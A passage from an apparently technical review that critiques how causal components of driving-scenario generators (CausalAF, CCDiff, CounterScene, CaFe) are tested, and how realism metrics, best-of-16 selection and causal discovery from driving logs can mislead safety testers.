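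Ding and colleagues also added irrelevant vehicles to the pedestrian scene. The version without masks got steadily worse as more were added, while the full version stayed about the same. They conclude that the masks work by removing irrelevant information. This is good evidence that hiding irrelevant objects helps. The experts' graph shows which objects to hide, but a simple list of relevant objects would do that too, without any arrows.

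None of these experiments tested a wrong graph as sparse as the correct one. The version without masks amounts to a full graph, so the experiments compare a sparse, correct graph with a dense one. Testing an equally sparse wrong graph would take little work. The pedestrian scene has four objects and therefore twelve possible arrows between them. The experts drew one, from the parked vehicle to the ego vehicle, which leaves eleven wrong graphs with a single arrow. One of these would give the network information about the irrelevant vehicle, instead of the parked one, when it places the ego vehicle. If the collision rate stayed near 0.83, the experts' arrow would have contributed little. A graph with no arrows between objects would also be useful to test, because it is even sparser than the correct one.

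The order mask needs a similar control. It restricts the order in which the generator can add objects. A network may learn faster when that order varies less, so a fixed order with no causal meaning might help just as much.

The gain may also come from faster learning. All versions trained for 500 episodes, and a network without masks could in principle learn to ignore the irrelevant vehicle with longer training. Ding and colleagues present efficiency as a main benefit of their method, which matters to a developer with limited computing time. But faster learning would not mean that the masked generator produces scenes the unmasked one could never learn to produce.

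*CARGO* (2026) trains groups of self-driving vehicles to cooperate, rather than generating scenarios, and infers a causal graph of which vehicles affect which others. In medium traffic, replacing this graph with one that connected every vehicle to every other cut the success rate from 50.67% to 23.00% and raised the crash rate from 2.67% to 16.00%. The difference is large, but this too is a comparison with a full graph.

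### CCDiff's sparse encoder

Lin and colleagues replaced the parts of CCDiff one at a time. Without the sparse encoder, the number of arrows has no limit, so each driver's next action can depend on many more road users. The table gives the results with five controlled road users. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Version | Scenes with a collision | Off-road rate | FDE (metres) | Comfort distance |
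|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CCDiff | 46% | 1.02% | 6.59 | 2.25 |
| Without the sparse encoder | 42% | 0.91% | 5.79 | 1.22 |
| Guidance over the whole scene | 40% | 1.06% | 6.82 | 1.94 |
| Vehicles ranked by distance | 37% | 1.49% | 5.96 | 2.34 |
| Vehicles ranked by people | 31% | 1.93% | 7.84 | 3.14 |

Without the sparse encoder, CCDiff did better on all three measures of realism. Its paths ended 0.8 metres closer to the recorded ones, and its comfort distance fell by almost half. It did worse only on collision rate, which fell by four points, well within the margin of error.

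Removing the encoder improved the comfort distance in eleven of the twelve settings in the paper and its supplement, which vary the number of controlled road users and the update interval. The final displacement error was lower in six settings and higher in six. The collision rate fell in six, rose in four and stayed the same in two. The largest fall, from 52% to 44%, came when the simulator updated the scene only every five seconds.

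The sparse encoder therefore seems to make the driving less smooth, with no clear effect on how closely the paths follow the recording. It may increase collisions when CCDiff steers many vehicles or updates the scene rarely, but 100 scenes are too few to be sure. These results weaken the paper's central claim, because Lin and colleagues introduced the causal graph partly to make the traffic more realistic. They are also evidence that sparsity does not always help. Fewer connections helped CausalAF, which learned from scratch by trial and error, but did not clearly help CCDiff, which learned from thousands of recorded paths. With that much data, a network may learn by itself which road users to ignore.

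### The choice of vehicle

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ranking, which decides whom to steer, matters most, and the collision rates support this. CCDiff's own ranking produced more collisions than ranking by distance in eleven of the twelve settings, by about 9 points on average. The settings share the same 100 scenes, so the results aren't independent, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

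The evidence on realism is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Lin and colleagues write that the alternative rankings increased the final displacement error by about a metre. This is true of ranking by people, but ranking by distance gave a lower error with two to five controlled road users and a higher one with one, ten or all of them. Ranking by distance did send more vehicles off the road in most settings.

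The results when CCDiff steers every road user raise a more serious doubt. The ranking should make no difference there, because nobody is left out. Yet collisions occurred in 51% of scenes with CCDiff's ranking, 36% with ranking by distance and 33% with ranking by people. These gaps are larger than the margin of error. The versions probably differ in something besides the choice of vehicles, which could also explain part of the advantage of CCDiff's ranking in the other settings.

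Even if the ranking works, causal knowledge may not be the reason. CCDiff keeps a link only between road users whose time-to-collision is below a set limit. A rule that steers vehicles already close to a crash should produce more crashes, regardless of who influences whom. Comparing CCDiff with a version that ranks vehicles by time-to-collision alone, without the learned weights, would show whether the rest of the graph adds anything.

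Jing and colleagues tested the choice of vehicle more directly by changing only CounterScene's selection rule and keeping its generator and guidance. The results are averages for scenes of 3 and 7 seconds.

| Selection rule | Collision rate | ADE (metres) | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vehicle | 10.0% | 1.024 | 1.4% |
| CCDiff's rule | 8.0% | 1.036 | 1.4% |
| Distance, as in SAFE-SIM | 9.5% | 1.004 | 1.3% |
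| CounterScene's rule | 11.0% | 0.721 | 1.1% |

Jing and colleagues point out that CCDiff's rule did worse than a random choice, but the gap is two scenes in 100 and could easily be chance. CounterScene's lead in collisions could easily be chance too. Its three-point lead over CCDiff's rule has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, even counting the 3-second and 7-second runs as separate scenes. The comparison also puts CCDiff's rule at a disadvantage, because the rule looks for groups of conflicting vehicles and was not designed to find one vehicle to send into the ego vehicle.

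The displacement error, however, was 28% lower with CounterScene's rule than with the next best rule, while the three alternatives were almost identical. Jing and colleagues explain that if the program picks an irrelevant vehicle, the guidance has to divert it a long way to cause a crash. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the selected vehicle having caused anything, because a vehicle whose path already passes close to the ego vehicle's path needs less of a detour.

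CounterScene's rule also used the recorded future, which gave it an advantage over a rule based on present positions. CounterScene stores no target for a scene in which no vehicle passes its filters. If any of the 100 scenes had no target and ran without guidance, their traffic would have stayed close to the recording and lowered the average error. A fairer test would give every rule the same information about the future and include only scenes in which CounterScene's rule finds a target.

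Other generators benefit from choosing the right vehicle without using a causal graph. CCFM's selector scores vehicles by their distance, approach angle and how their lanes connect. When Li and colleagues fixed the collision type in advance, the collision rate was between 27.7% and 40.0%. It rose to 46.4% when the selector chose the vehicle and the type together. In the earlier CrashDojo experiments, choosing the vehicle by crash type produced about three times as many collisions with a learned driving program as choosing at random. That gap is well outside the margin of error for 100 scenes, but it almost disappeared against a rule-based program.

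Of the components, the choice of vehicle thus has the most support across different teams. But the successful rules rely on geometry, timing and knowledge of common crash types. None of them estimates how much one driver's behaviour affects another's, so their success is not evidence that a generator needs such an estimate.

### CounterScene's timing and its untested graph

Jing and colleagues also removed parts of CounterScene's guidance, including timing compression, which gradually closes the gap between the two vehicles' arrival times. The "basic guidance" version lacks all four parts listed in the table and only pulls the vehicles towards the conflict point and each other.

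| Version | Collisions, 3 s | Collisions, 7 s | Collisions, 10 s | ADE, 10 s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guidance | 4% | 18% | 32% | 2.32 |
| Without the jerk penalty | 4% | 17% | 30% | 2.38 |
| Without weights for conflict type | 3% | 15% | 27% | 2.35 |
| Without growing strength | 3% | 15% | 27% | 2.36 |
| Without timing compression | 2% | 13% | 24% | 2.33 |
| Basic guidance | 2% | 11% | 20% | 2.42 |

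Removing timing compression had a larger effect than removing any other single part at all three lengths, but it barely changed the displacement error. The versions also rank in almost the same order at each length. This consistency suggests that the effect is real, even though the 8-point difference at 10 seconds is within the margin of error. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports both 26% and 32% for the full system at 10 seconds, a gap nearly as large as the effect.

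Unsurprisingly, closing the gap between two vehicles' arrival times produces more crashes. Like the danger score, the guidance works the same way whether a driver kept that gap deliberately or by chance. The experiment therefore shows that changing the timing is an effective way to produce collisions, but not that the program has found what kept the original scenario safe.

None of the ablations in the paper or its appendix removes the causal interaction graph, so the graph's contribution is unknown. The graph is supposed to make a change in one driver's behaviour affect the right people. Jing and colleagues could test it by switching it off and comparing the results. This should not require a new model, because the graph is left out 10% of the time during training, so the finished network has already learned to generate traffic without it.

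The graph gives the network extra information about distances, speeds and time-to-collision, which could be useful without being causal. To test whether the structure itself helps, a second version would need to attach the same numbers to the wrong pairs of vehicles during both training and testing. Any remaining advantage of the real graph would then come from linking the right pairs.

### Fewer links without better driving

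*CaFe* has the most carefully controlled comparison of this kind. Its main versions share a basic network, training data and sampling method, but differ in the information each simulated driver has about the others. In the leaking version, drivers have access to one another's private plans. In the "history only" version, the part of the network that generates movements has no links between road users, so drivers respond only to what others have already done. The full CaFe model restores those links but uses them to carry predictions that any observer could make from past movements.

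| Version | Road users affected by others' private instructions | Collision rate | Lowest ADE of 32 runs (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private plans | 26.7% | 5.82% | 1.362 |
| History only | 0.0% | 10.42% | 1.654 |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 4.81% | 1.276 |

The history-only version has the fewest links but produces the worst driving, so sparsity can't explain CaFe's results. Cutting links stopped the leak, but it also removed the drivers' ability to anticipate. The improvement came from replacing information a driver could not have with a prediction a driver could reasonably make.

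The team also examined 500 encounters in which an instructed vehicle followed exactly the same path under each version. The responding vehicle hit it in 9.8% of history-only runs and 5.8% of CaFe runs. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Blocking access to private plans did not clearly improve these responses. The collision rate in the same encounters was 5.3% when drivers had that access, and the interval for the difference from CaFe includes zero. Blocking access also did not clearly improve how well vehicles followed their instructions. They performed 40.9% of instructed manoeuvres on time with access and 40.8% in CaFe. The causal restriction stopped drivers from reacting to plans they could not see, as intended, with little or no harm to the rest of the simulation.

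CaFe's restriction concerns what a driver can know at a given moment. It doesn't require the model to work out which road users influence which, so testing it can't replace the missing tests of CausalAF's arrows or CounterScene's graph. But CaFe's test does show that a causal component can pass a controlled test when its designers specify the error it should prevent and measure that error directly.

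## What realism scores measure and what they miss

Ding and colleagues tested their generator, CausalAF, by measuring how often its scenes ended in a near-contact, how well it learned, and how often driving policies trained on the scenes crashed. They did not compare any scene with a real crash. Song and colleagues' 2025 survey of generative AI for testing self-driving systems nevertheless presents CausalAF as showing that a simulation needs causal reasoning to reflect how safety works on real roads. The survey's tables list CausalAF under effectiveness, with collision rate as its measure, but not under realism. The survey's claim therefore rests on Ding and colleagues' argument that ordinary generators miss causal chains. That argument may be correct, but their experiments did not test it.

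The survey covers 91 studies and more than 160 measures. The same measure can count for or against a scenario, depending on the study. Some studies treat a low collision rate as a sign of realism, while others treat a high one as a sign that the scenarios are effective or dangerous. Most studies that measure distance from a recorded path treat a small distance as better, but one treats a large distance as evidence that a scenario is challenging.

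### Displacement error after a changed event

In an invented example, a recording shows a car driving along an empty street at 10 metres per second. A tester adds a pedestrian who steps into the road 15 metres ahead. If the driver brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in 8.3 metres, well short of the pedestrian. After three seconds, the simulated car is 21.7 metres behind its recorded position, because the car in the recording covered 30 metres in that time.

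The table compares this response with two worse ones over the same three seconds. It assumes that a simulated path continues after contact.

| Driver's response | Outcome | ADE (metres) | FDE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | Hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | Stops 6.7 metres short | 8.2 | 21.7 |

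Displacement error ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order. Reporting only the lowest error among several versions (minADE) makes this worse. A generator that produced 15 correct stops and one car that drove into the pedestrian would have a minADE of zero, because the car that hit the pedestrian matched the recorded path exactly.

Averaging over a whole scene makes the problem less visible but does not solve it. If the scene contains 20 road users and the other 19 follow their recorded paths, the correct stop raises the average error by 0.41 metres. That is about twice CounterScene's lead over CCDiff in long nuScenes scenes, so one appropriate emergency stop could reverse a ranking that close.

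Jing and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a small displacement error shows that the intervention stayed minimal and physically plausible. This argument holds for road users whom the change should not affect. If the pedestrian steps out on one street, cars on the next street should drive as they did in the recording, and any deviation is a fault. The same applies to everyone in the scene before the pedestrian moves.

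The argument fails for the driver who has to brake and for anyone who has to respond to that driver. A small deviation can also be unlikely. A car that drifts two metres into the oncoming lane has a much smaller error than a car that makes an emergency stop, but few drivers would drift that far on a clear road. It would be fairer to leave the road users who ought to respond out of the displacement error and judge them by other means.

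### Rates of collision, road departure and hard braking

Collision rate alone does not measure realism. A simulator can reduce the rate to zero by making every road user stand still, as Montali and colleagues point out, or raise it by steering vehicles into each other. The rate is informative only when compared with the real collision rate in the same circumstances, a comparison the NeuralNDE team made for one roundabout.

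Several entrants in Waymo's 2023 contest designed their models to avoid collisions. One searched for combinations of paths in which nobody collided, and another discarded simulated futures that contained a collision. Montali and colleagues warn that this excludes some real traffic behavior, because some real drivers are distracted. Discarding futures with collisions can also remove collisions that the ego vehicle caused, which makes the driving software look safer than it is.

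The off-road rate helps find gross errors, such as a car driving across a field when nothing threatens it. In a pre-crash scenario, however, a driver may swerve onto the verge to avoid a pedestrian. The off-road rate treats this swerve the same as a random departure, and it does not penalize a driver who stays in the lane and hits the pedestrian.

Comfort scores have a similar bias, because the recorded driving they use as a standard is mostly uneventful. Emergency braking is rough, while a driver who never notices the danger drives smoothly until the impact. Removing CCDiff's sparse encoder made the traffic smoother, as noted earlier, but we can't tell from the score whether this removed some unnatural jerks or some justified braking.

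Jing and colleagues' results give little reason to trust the hard-braking rate as a better sign of realism than the collision rate. They argue that an ego vehicle that brakes hard has met a danger it recognised, whereas a collision may result from an implausible path. In the long nuScenes scenes, however, the hard-braking rate was 1.4% for CTG, 1.5% for CCDiff and 1.8% for CounterScene, although their collision rates were 2.0%, 12.3% and 22.7%. STRIVE had a collision rate of 15.3% and a hard-braking rate of 0.1%.

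When the team applied the same models to nuPlan, CCDiff's hard-braking rate rose about tenfold, to between 15.6% and 17.2%. The team had selected those scenes for potential conflicts, which may explain some of the increase. The faulty formula may also contribute, because its result depends on the direction a vehicle faces. Even a correct formula would count braking hard for a harmless parked car the same as braking hard for a pedestrian.

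### The realism meta-metric

Waymo's meta-metric avoids the main fault of displacement error because it compares the recording with the spread of 32 simulated versions instead of requiring one exact path. It still measures how well a simulator reproduces what happened, and the recordings contain no imposed events, so it doesn't test how the simulator responds to them.

Montali and colleagues calculated a score of 0.722 for a program that copied the recorded future 32 times. The winning entry of 2023 scored 0.645. No entrant could submit such a program, since the recorded futures were secret, and the team used its score as a practical upper limit. The program that sets this limit has no causal validity, because it only replays the log.

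The 2023 scoring method also ignores much of the timing. To score speed, it pools a road user's simulated speeds from all eight seconds into one histogram. Montali and colleagues chose this to avoid penalising a driver who does something plausible slightly earlier or later than in the recording.

The pooling also removes the order of cause and effect. Suppose a recorded driver travels at 10 metres per second for four seconds, then stops for a pedestrian and waits for four. A simulated driver waits for the first four seconds, then drives off at 10 metres per second just as the pedestrian steps out. Apart from brief acceleration and braking, both drivers spend half the time at 10 metres per second and half at zero, so they have the same speed histogram and the same score for speed. The collision component would detect the error only if the simulated driver hit the pedestrian.

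Entrants in the 2023 contest had to simulate only the road users present in the data when the simulation began, and nobody could appear later. A pedestrian hidden behind a van at the start might therefore not count. Montali and colleagues acknowledged that driving software has to be cautious near places where someone may emerge, and they planned to score the appearance of new road users in a later contest.

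Confounding creates a deeper difficulty. In the earlier example of pedestrians who watch for a yielding driver, 89.5% of drivers braked in the log, but only 67.5% would brake if a tester made the pedestrian step out. Suppose a scoring program takes the probability that a generator gives to each recorded response and calculates the geometric mean. A generator that always gives braking a probability of 0.895 scores

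$$0.895^{0.895}\times 0.105^{0.105}\approx 0.71$$

and one that always gives it 0.675 scores

$$0.675^{0.895}\times 0.325^{0.105}\approx 0.63$$

The generator that would be right in the tester's experiment therefore gets the lower score. An ideal generator would use 0.895 when pedestrians choose when to step and 0.675 when the tester does. It would also score 0.71, the same as a generator that is wrong about every imposed step, and more recordings would not separate their scores.

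Rare encounters also have little effect on an average score. If one road user in 50 is in a close encounter, and the score for those road users falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the overall score falls by 0.008, slightly less than the 0.009 gap between the top two entries in 2023. This helps explain why the score barely changed in the *CaFe* experiments when instructions leaked between drivers, and why Schofield and colleagues needed a separate replay test to find traffic that failed to react to the ego vehicle.

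Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with ego vehicles that the entrants don't control. That would make the score more useful to a safety tester, provided the ego vehicles behave differently than they did in the recordings. The entries would then have to be scored against something other than the recordings, because no recording shows how the surrounding drivers would have responded.

### Keeping the most dangerous of 16 runs

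For every method, Jing and colleagues kept only the most dangerous of 16 versions of each scene. If each version has the same independent probability $p$ of ending in a collision, the probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

Under this assumption, a generator that produces a collision in 1% of its runs would have a reported collision rate of 15%, and one that does so in 5% of runs would have a rate of 56%. CounterScene's 22.7% would correspond to a collision in about 1.6% of individual runs, and CCDiff's 12.3% to about 0.8%.

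Real scenes differ, so the true figures could be far from these. CounterScene's rate per run would be 1.4% if every scene that produced a collision did so in only one of its 16 runs, and 22.7% if those scenes did so in all 16. For CCDiff, the range is 0.8% to 12.3%. The ranges overlap, so the reported results don't establish which method produces more collisions in an ordinary run.

Giving every method 16 attempts favours methods whose output varies a lot, although it is a fair way to compare which one finds a dangerous scene within a fixed number of attempts. Suppose that, out of 100 scenes, one generator produces a collision in all 16 runs for 15 scenes, and another produces a collision in only one of the 16 runs for 25 scenes. The second scores higher, 25% to 15%, although the first produces nearly ten times as many collisions.

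Selection also distorts the behaviour of the other drivers. If a simulated driver fails to brake for a pedestrian in 10.5% of runs, 83% of scenes will have at least one such failure in 16 runs. With the correct failure rate of 32.5%, the figure is 99.8%. The selected scenes from either generator would mostly show drivers who fail to brake, so a tester couldn't use them to judge how often drivers respond. Reporting the results of all 16 runs alongside the selected one would fix this without extra computation.

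### Simulated and real collisions of automated vehicles

Most realism scores compare generated scenarios with ordinary traffic. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, instead compares simulated collisions with real ones.

The real collisions came from reports that companies testing automated vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports filed by June 2023, the team used 282. It excluded 67 older reports that were hard to read or gave too little information, and 254 in which the vehicle was not driving itself. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection built by using random choice, a search algorithm and reinforcement learning to find dangerous situations for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The team used 1,049 of its 1,050 collisions.

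The two sources share only five attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, unusual road conditions and type of collision. The table compares some of the results for weather, lighting and type of collision. It omits road surface, which DeepScenario set to match the weather.

| Share of collisions | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
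| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The even split between clear weather and rain reflects DeepScenario's settings, which used each about equally often. None of the simulated collisions happened in fog or on roads with obstructions or construction work.

The team then measured how similar individual collisions were. They turned each collision into a list of 32 zeros and ones, with one position for each possible value of each attribute, and compressed each list to six numbers. After they removed duplicates, 40 real collisions and 24 simulated ones remained. Seventeen of the simulated collisions exactly matched a real one. No simulated collision was more than 1.07 units from its nearest real one, while the most isolated real collision was 1.40 units from its nearest real neighbour. Song and colleagues concluded that the two sets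 differed in their proportions but contained similar scenarios.

This is weak evidence of realism. DeepScenario used two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, and its collisions fell into six types. All 24 possible combinations occur in the data. The distance measure compares only these combinations of labels, not speeds, gaps or what anyone did before the impact. A rear-end collision on a clear day has the same labels whether the driver behind was looking at a phone or a program steered the car into the one ahead.

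The team also wanted to know which attributes cause collisions and whether the simulations include them in the right proportion, but could not answer either question. For example, only 5.0% of the real collisions happened in rain, although San Francisco had precipitation on 18.6% of days in 2023. The difference is statistically significant, but it does not show that rain prevents collisions, because the companies may have tested less in wet weather and the reports do not give the distance driven in each condition.

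The share of driving done in rain is missing, and it could reverse the conclusion. If the vehicles did 2% of their driving in rain, the collision rate in rain would be about 2.6 times as high as in dry weather. If they did 18.6% of it in rain, the rate would be less than a quarter as high as in dry weather. Even if that share were known, a busier route or a different time of day could confound the comparison. The team had the same problem with darkness, which accounted for a smaller share of collisions than of the hours in a day.

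Song and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish when, where and in what conditions they test, including the drives on which nothing happened. They want scenario generators to cover a wider range of conditions, and developers to check whether simulated rain has the right effects on tyres and sensors. If a causal analysis becomes possible, they say, the attributes it identifies should take priority in simulation. They also suggest testing newly discovered types of simulated collision in the field and using the results to adjust the simulations.

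The lead developer of DeepScenario largely agreed with the findings in an interview. The simulator could not produce snow or construction sites, changed the weather instantly, and sometimes threw vehicles into the air after a collision. A wider range of conditions would also have required much more computing.

Better records could show whether rain or darkness makes collisions more common, but not whether a simulated driver responds correctly when a pedestrian steps out in the rain, because collision reports leave out the encounters in which somebody braked in time.

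### Tests that could reveal a wrong response

A direct test of causal validity would change one event and compare the simulated responses with human ones. For example, researchers could put people in a driving simulator and randomize whether the parked van is there, which removes the confounding found in data from ordinary streets. The generator would then simulate the same approaches with and without the van, and the researchers would compare when and how hard the human and simulated drivers brake.

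Such a test can be small. If 67.5% of 100 drivers braked for an imposed step into the road, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to reject a generator in which 89.5% brake. The main weakness is that people may be more alert in a driving simulator than in everyday driving. The papers on CausalAF, CCDiff and CounterScene report no such comparison.

Another test removes a road user who should not matter and checks that nobody's behaviour changes. Roelofs and colleagues did this with prediction models. For a generator, a tester would need many runs with and without the road user, since two runs can differ by chance. The tester would also need to remove some road users who do matter. Otherwise, a simulator that replayed the log would pass, because its traffic never responds to anything.

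*CausalDriveBench* offers labels that could support such a test. It sorts what is visible in a nuScenes scene into three groups according to its effect on the ego vehicle:

- Something is active if removing it from the last two seconds would change the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or direction. A green light is active if the ego vehicle is driving on because of it.
- Something is dormant if it has no such effect now but could acquire one within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing.
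- Everything else is a distractor, such as a car parked well out of the way.

The dormant group matters most for pre-crash scenarios. Removing a waiting pedestrian may leave the ego vehicle's motion unchanged, so a generator that ignores all waiting pedestrians would pass a simple removal test. That generator would fail once one stepped into the road, so a good test would also make dormant road users act.

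The benchmark tests driving models, not scenario generators. It contains 7,285 questions, some of which ask what the ego vehicle would have done if something in the scene had been different. It also has 1,000 reference paths for changed scenes. The team tested ten driving models that work with images and language, and three general-purpose ones. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

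Its results support the case against relying on displacement error in recorded scenes. That error had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the share of questions a model answered correctly. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error in recorded scenes, 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres when a question imposed a change. WiseAD's error fell from 2.91 to 1.97 metres, the smallest of any model in the changed scenes.

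A model's error in recorded scenes still gives some indication of its error after an imposed change. In the published figures, the two errors have a correlation of about 0.60, which falls to 0.39 without Orion, the worst model on both. A model that can't predict ordinary driving is unlikely to respond well to a changed event, but predicting ordinary driving well doesn't guarantee a good response.

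The benchmark also shows how hard it is to score changed scenes. Language models and software tools, rather than human drivers, produced its reference paths, and the team checked that these avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The score is the distance from a single reference path, so a model that swerves when the reference brakes can get a large error for a reasonable response. Some models also had lower errors in changed scenes than in recorded ones simply by producing short, generic paths. A test needs some changes that call for braking and others that call for no response, so that a model can't do well by always stopping.

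Testers could also check whether generated scenarios lead to the same decision about driving software as real encounters would. In an invented example, an emergency braking system prevents 80% of the collisions that happen when drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian, but causes 100 rear-end collisions per 1,000 encounters. If 10.5% of drivers fail to brake in the generated scenarios, the system would prevent 84 collisions per 1,000 encounters and cause 100, so the developer would reject it. If 32.5% of real drivers fail to brake, the system would prevent 260 and cause the same 100.

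This test measures what a safety tester ultimately cares about, and Wu's method for weighting crashes by their effect on a safety system has a similar aim. But agreement on one system may not mean agreement on another. A generator that makes pedestrians too careless and drivers too cautious might lead testers to the right conclusion about emergency braking, because its errors cancel out, but to the wrong one about a system that warns pedestrians. Testers would need to check for agreement on several systems that prevent collisions in different ways.

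### What European rules ask of simulations

In the European Union, a manufacturer seeking approval for an automated vehicle must validate any simulation tools it uses, according to the survey by Song and colleagues. It must also define performance requirements, test the vehicle, document the results and maintain a safety management system. *Synthetic vs. Real* adds that the tests must include reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios as well as those observed in traffic. Neither summary mentions testing how simulated road users respond to a changed event.

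Validating a simulator can mean the much narrower task of comparing it with proving-ground tests. In one method that Song and colleagues describe, engineers run the same test in simulation and on a proving ground, and accept the simulation if the results differ by no more than a set tolerance. This can show that the simulated ego vehicle brakes and steers like the real one, but if the other road users on the proving ground are dummies or follow a script, the comparison can't show whether a simulated driver would brake for a pedestrian as a person would.

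## Can the right causal structure be learned from driving data?

Researchers can't identify the right causal structure from driving logs alone, because different structures can produce the same log. Choosing between them requires either assumptions about how drivers behave or evidence from events that someone deliberately caused. Most published attempts to infer causal graphs from traffic rely on assumptions.

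### Two models that fit the same log

In this invented example, one car follows another towards a traffic light that is red half the time. The lead driver always brakes on red and never on green. In the car-watching model, the follower looks only at the lead car and brakes after it does. In the light-watching model, the follower looks only at the light and brakes on red. In both models, the follower starts to brake half a second after the lead car.

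| Situation | Lead car | Car-watching follower | Light-watching follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, in the log | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Green light, in the log | Keeps going | Keeps going | Keeps going |
| Green light, tester makes the lead car brake | Brakes | Brakes and stops | Keeps going and hits the lead car |

Only the first two situations occur in the log, so both models fit it perfectly, however long it is. The log records the colour of the light and the order of events, but this information doesn't distinguish the models. A generator trained on this log could learn either rule or a mixture of the two, and no score calculated from the log would show which it had learned.

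The log does limit the possible answers. Write $L$ for "the lead car brakes" and $F$ for "the follower brakes". Then

$$P(L,F)\;\le\;P(F\mid do(L))\;\le\;P(L,F)+1-P(L)$$

The lower limit assumes that, in the encounters where the lead car kept going, the follower would never have braked if the lead car had braked, and the upper limit assumes that it always would have. Here the range is 0.5 to 1. The light-watching follower, which brakes only when the light is red, is at 0.5, and the car-watching follower is at 1. For green lights alone, where the lead car never brakes in the log, the range is 0 to 1, so the log gives no information.

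For the earlier example of pedestrians who step out, the same formula gives a range of 44.75% to 94.75%, which includes both the misleading 89.5% from the log and the correct 67.5%.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, similarly prove that an artificial agent's behaviour in observed settings need not determine its behaviour under a new intervention. In their example, a medical AI system has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Some patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease agree on everything observed so far but differ about these patients. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it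 will choose.

This observer has better data than a driving log provides because the data include the results of both treatments. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out some decisions. The condition is easier to meet when the imposed situation was common in the data, but pre-crash tests seldom impose common situations. Bellot and colleagues assume that agents always choose what they believe is best, which many drivers don't do, but the range for the two cars doesn't depend on that assumption.

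### Assumptions that would close the gap

A log can show how the follower would respond if three conditions hold:

- There are no hidden common causes. Suppose the lead driver sometimes brakes on green for a pedestrian whom the follower can also see. If the log leaves out the pedestrian, a researcher can't tell whether the follower reacted to the pedestrian or to the lead car.
- The data vary enough. The lead car has to brake on green now and then, for a reason that doesn't affect the follower directly, such as a warning on the lead driver's dashboard. A few such cases would separate the two models.
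- The mechanisms are stable. The follower has to obey the same rule throughout the log and in the test. A driver who watches the light from a distance and the lead car from close up switches from one model to the other within seconds.

Recording more variables helps with the first condition and recording more traffic helps with the second, but a researcher can't confirm from the log alone that nothing important is missing. Algorithms that discover a whole causal graph usually need further assumptions. The PC algorithm, for example, removes the link between two variables if they are independent after conditioning on other variables. Several graphs can imply the same pattern of independence, so the algorithm often leaves some links without a direction.

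### Causal discovery on real drivers

*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) tested ten causal discovery methods on one of the simplest interactions in traffic. Each scene contained a lead car that changed speed, a car following it and an unrelated third vehicle. The correct causal graph had a single arrow, from the lead car to the follower. The methods received only the three vehicles' speeds or accelerations.

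The team hand-picked 50 scenes from recordings by Lyft's automated vehicles in Palo Alto, and a program extracted 3,395 more from highD, the German drone recordings. They also generated artificial scenes in which the follower always reacted after half a second.

Four of the methods build on Granger causality. They draw an arrow from the lead car to the follower if both cars' past speeds together predict the follower's speed better than the follower's past speeds alone. DYNOTEARS instead fits one linear model of how each vehicle's motion depends on the recent motion of all the vehicles, and draws arrows for the largest weights.

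Howard and Kunze measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds. A method that always found the true arrow but also added one false arrow would score 0.67. On the artificial scenes, some methods scored close to the maximum of 1. On real traffic, DYNOTEARS scored highest, at about 0.565, and two methods failed almost completely.

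Howard and Kunze attribute the drop mainly to two differences besides noise. Real drivers' reaction times vary, and a real scene of 30 seconds or less contains a few interactions at most, while the artificial scenes contained 12 in about a minute.

For the real scenes, the researchers selected pairs of cars that changed speed together and assumed, as the correct answer, that the follower had reacted to the lead car. On a motorway, both drivers may have reacted to the same brake lights further ahead. The benchmark would then penalise a method that correctly reported no causal arrow between the two cars, so even a perfect score would not show that a method can distinguish a driver reacting to the lead car from one reacting to brake lights further ahead.

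Success on simulated data can also mislead. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for testing discovery methods, includes a simulated example with four variables in which DYNOTEARS recovered the graph exactly. When the researchers rescaled the data so that the variables' variances no longer revealed their causal order, the method misplaced most of the arrows. In simulated data, effects often vary more than their causes because each step adds noise, so an algorithm can infer the order from variance alone. Real variables needn't follow that pattern, and their variances depend on the units of measurement.

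### Simulating what the driver would have faced

In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), the same two researchers, Howard and Kunze, then tried to replace the missing experiments with simulation. Their method first converts each recorded path into decisions, such as "slow to 20 metres per second within four seconds". For each pair of decisions by different drivers, it then simulates four versions of the scene: with both decisions, with only the earlier one, with only the later one, and with neither.

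Suppose the lead car slows from 30 to 20 metres per second and a car 30 metres behind does the same. If only the lead car slowed, the follower would soon hit it. There would be no collision if both cars slowed, if only the follower slowed, or if neither did, so the program concludes that the lead car's decision to slow caused the follower's. It also infers a causal link when a follower speeds up and would have hit the lead car if that car had not sped up first.

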